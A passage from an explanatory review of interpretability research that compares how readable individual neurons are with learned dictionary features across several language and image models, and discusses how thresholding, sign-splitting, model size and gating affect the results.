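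Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it, since a neuron that looks harmless could play a different role in combination with others. The same concern applies to learned features, so it does not favour neurons or features.

Cammarata accepts that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

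*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports these claims with more quantitative evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons. It groups each neuron's activations by the circuits the neuron takes part in, and calls each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were polysemantic.

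AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model used in three tests. The judge distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. At high activations, its token-by-token predictions undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

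Ninety-five per cent is far above the 53 per cent that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found for the top 32 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies differ in model, activation range and the effort put into each description, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to any one of these. But the higher score makes it seem much less likely that Llama's near-chance scores reflect a basic property of gated neurons.

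Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron matters mostly at the extremes of its range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised Qwen's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. The remaining 7.8 per cent is a much larger share than the 0.6 per cent that top-k thresholding keeps in Gemma 3 4B with k = 64. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because Qwen's router has already excluded most of the experts, but they suggest that the activations that matter include some below the strongest, where neurons are harder to interpret.

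### What a neuron adds to the output

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In one of their examples, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" both for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and for questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. The Transluce description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John".

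The 1 per cent figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because it concerns one case at a time. Neuron 5039 in Gemma 3 4B fires on both "red" and "transparent", but the two meanings rarely apply to the same token. The neuron could pass this test and still be ambiguous to someone reading a circuit.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable from them.

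A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How much comes from the tests and dictionaries?

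The 2023 and 2026 studies differ in more than the models they examined. The GPT-2 XL audits are the clearest evidence that method affects the results, because they cover the same network. They do not show how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard. Scoring Cammarata's descriptions with OpenAI's original test would help separate the two.

Better tools can improve the descriptions of both neurons and features, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap. Neuron descriptions probably have more room to improve, since the median feature in Anthropic's one-layer model already scored 12 out of 14. But none of the audit percentages has a matching figure for features.

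Arora and colleagues shrank neuron circuits by switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations. That switch cannot explain the better descriptions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already used MLP activations for their descriptions in 2023.

Sign-splitting matters only for gated models, so leaving it out did not weaken the old GPT-2 results. In Llama, it can reveal neuron 2760's role in producing "John". The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so ranking texts by its highest activations would miss this role.

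Sign-splitting therefore corrects an error that arose with newer models, rather than giving their neurons an advantage over GPT-2's. It also cannot explain the small gaps that Ye and colleagues found, because they did not count negative activations as a separate unit.

A weak dictionary would narrow the gap without any improvement in neurons. This may have happened in Gemma and Llama, because the SAEs in the benchmark were narrow and skip transcoders are easier to describe than SAEs. Better dictionaries could widen the gap in these models, although they might also widen it in GPT-2.

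### How much comes from the models?

Model size seems to explain little. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the number of neurons per layer rises tenfold, while the description score falls slightly, from 0.727 to 0.693. Thresholding with a fixed k of 10 also keeps a smaller share of neurons in larger models, which should have helped those models. Ye and colleagues conclude that adding neurons alone does not make them easier to interpret. Only absorption and RAVEL improved noticeably with size, and both are questionable measures of neurons.

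Cammarata's experiments with image models support the same conclusion. Versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly interpretable. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. However, Cammarata expects neurons for narrower concepts to be easier to recognise, so larger models could still be easier for a person who reads neurons one at a time.

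The effect of training data is harder to assess, because none of the comparisons above varies the data while holding a language model's size and architecture fixed. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so comparing them only shows the effect of size. EleutherAI trained them on about 300 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, and longer training might make neurons more specialised. The test text at least did not put Pythia at a disadvantage, since Ye and colleagues took it from the Pile, on which EleutherAI trained those models.

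Some evidence suggests that architecture can greatly affect how easy neurons are to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways meant to help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. But this was an image model, and the experiment did not test gated MLPs.

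Gating plausibly explains the pattern in the benchmark table. An ungated neuron counts as active only when its single input is positive, which is often rare after training. A gated neuron counts as active on many more tokens, mostly at low levels, unless its weak activations are removed. As expected, removing them helps gated neurons more than ungated ones.

A gated neuron also responds relatively less to partial matches. Suppose one input fits a neuron's weights and gives g = u = 3, while another fits half as well and gives g = u = 1.5. With a SiLU gate, the activations are 8.6 and 1.8, so the partial match produces 21 per cent of the full activation. In an ungated GELU neuron, inputs of 3 and 1.5 give activations of 3.0 and 1.4, so the partial match produces 47 per cent. If unrelated concepts mostly fit a neuron partially, top-k thresholding will remove more of them when the neuron has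 a gate.

The data are consistent with this mechanism but do not prove that gating is the cause, because Gemma and Llama also differ from Pythia in training data and other design choices. Anthropic's SoLU experiments changed the activation function to make neurons clearer, but SoLU has no second projection, so the experiments do not test the effect of a gate. Shazeer compared gated and ungated layers with the same number of parameters, but measured the models' performance, not the interpretability of their neurons.

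A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could train two small language models on the same data, one with GELU and one with SwiGLU, and match their parameter counts as Shazeer did. They would then train dictionaries with the same number of features per neuron on both models, split the gated neurons by sign, and score neurons and features with the same pipeline. If the gap were smaller in the SwiGLU model, gating would be the likely reason.
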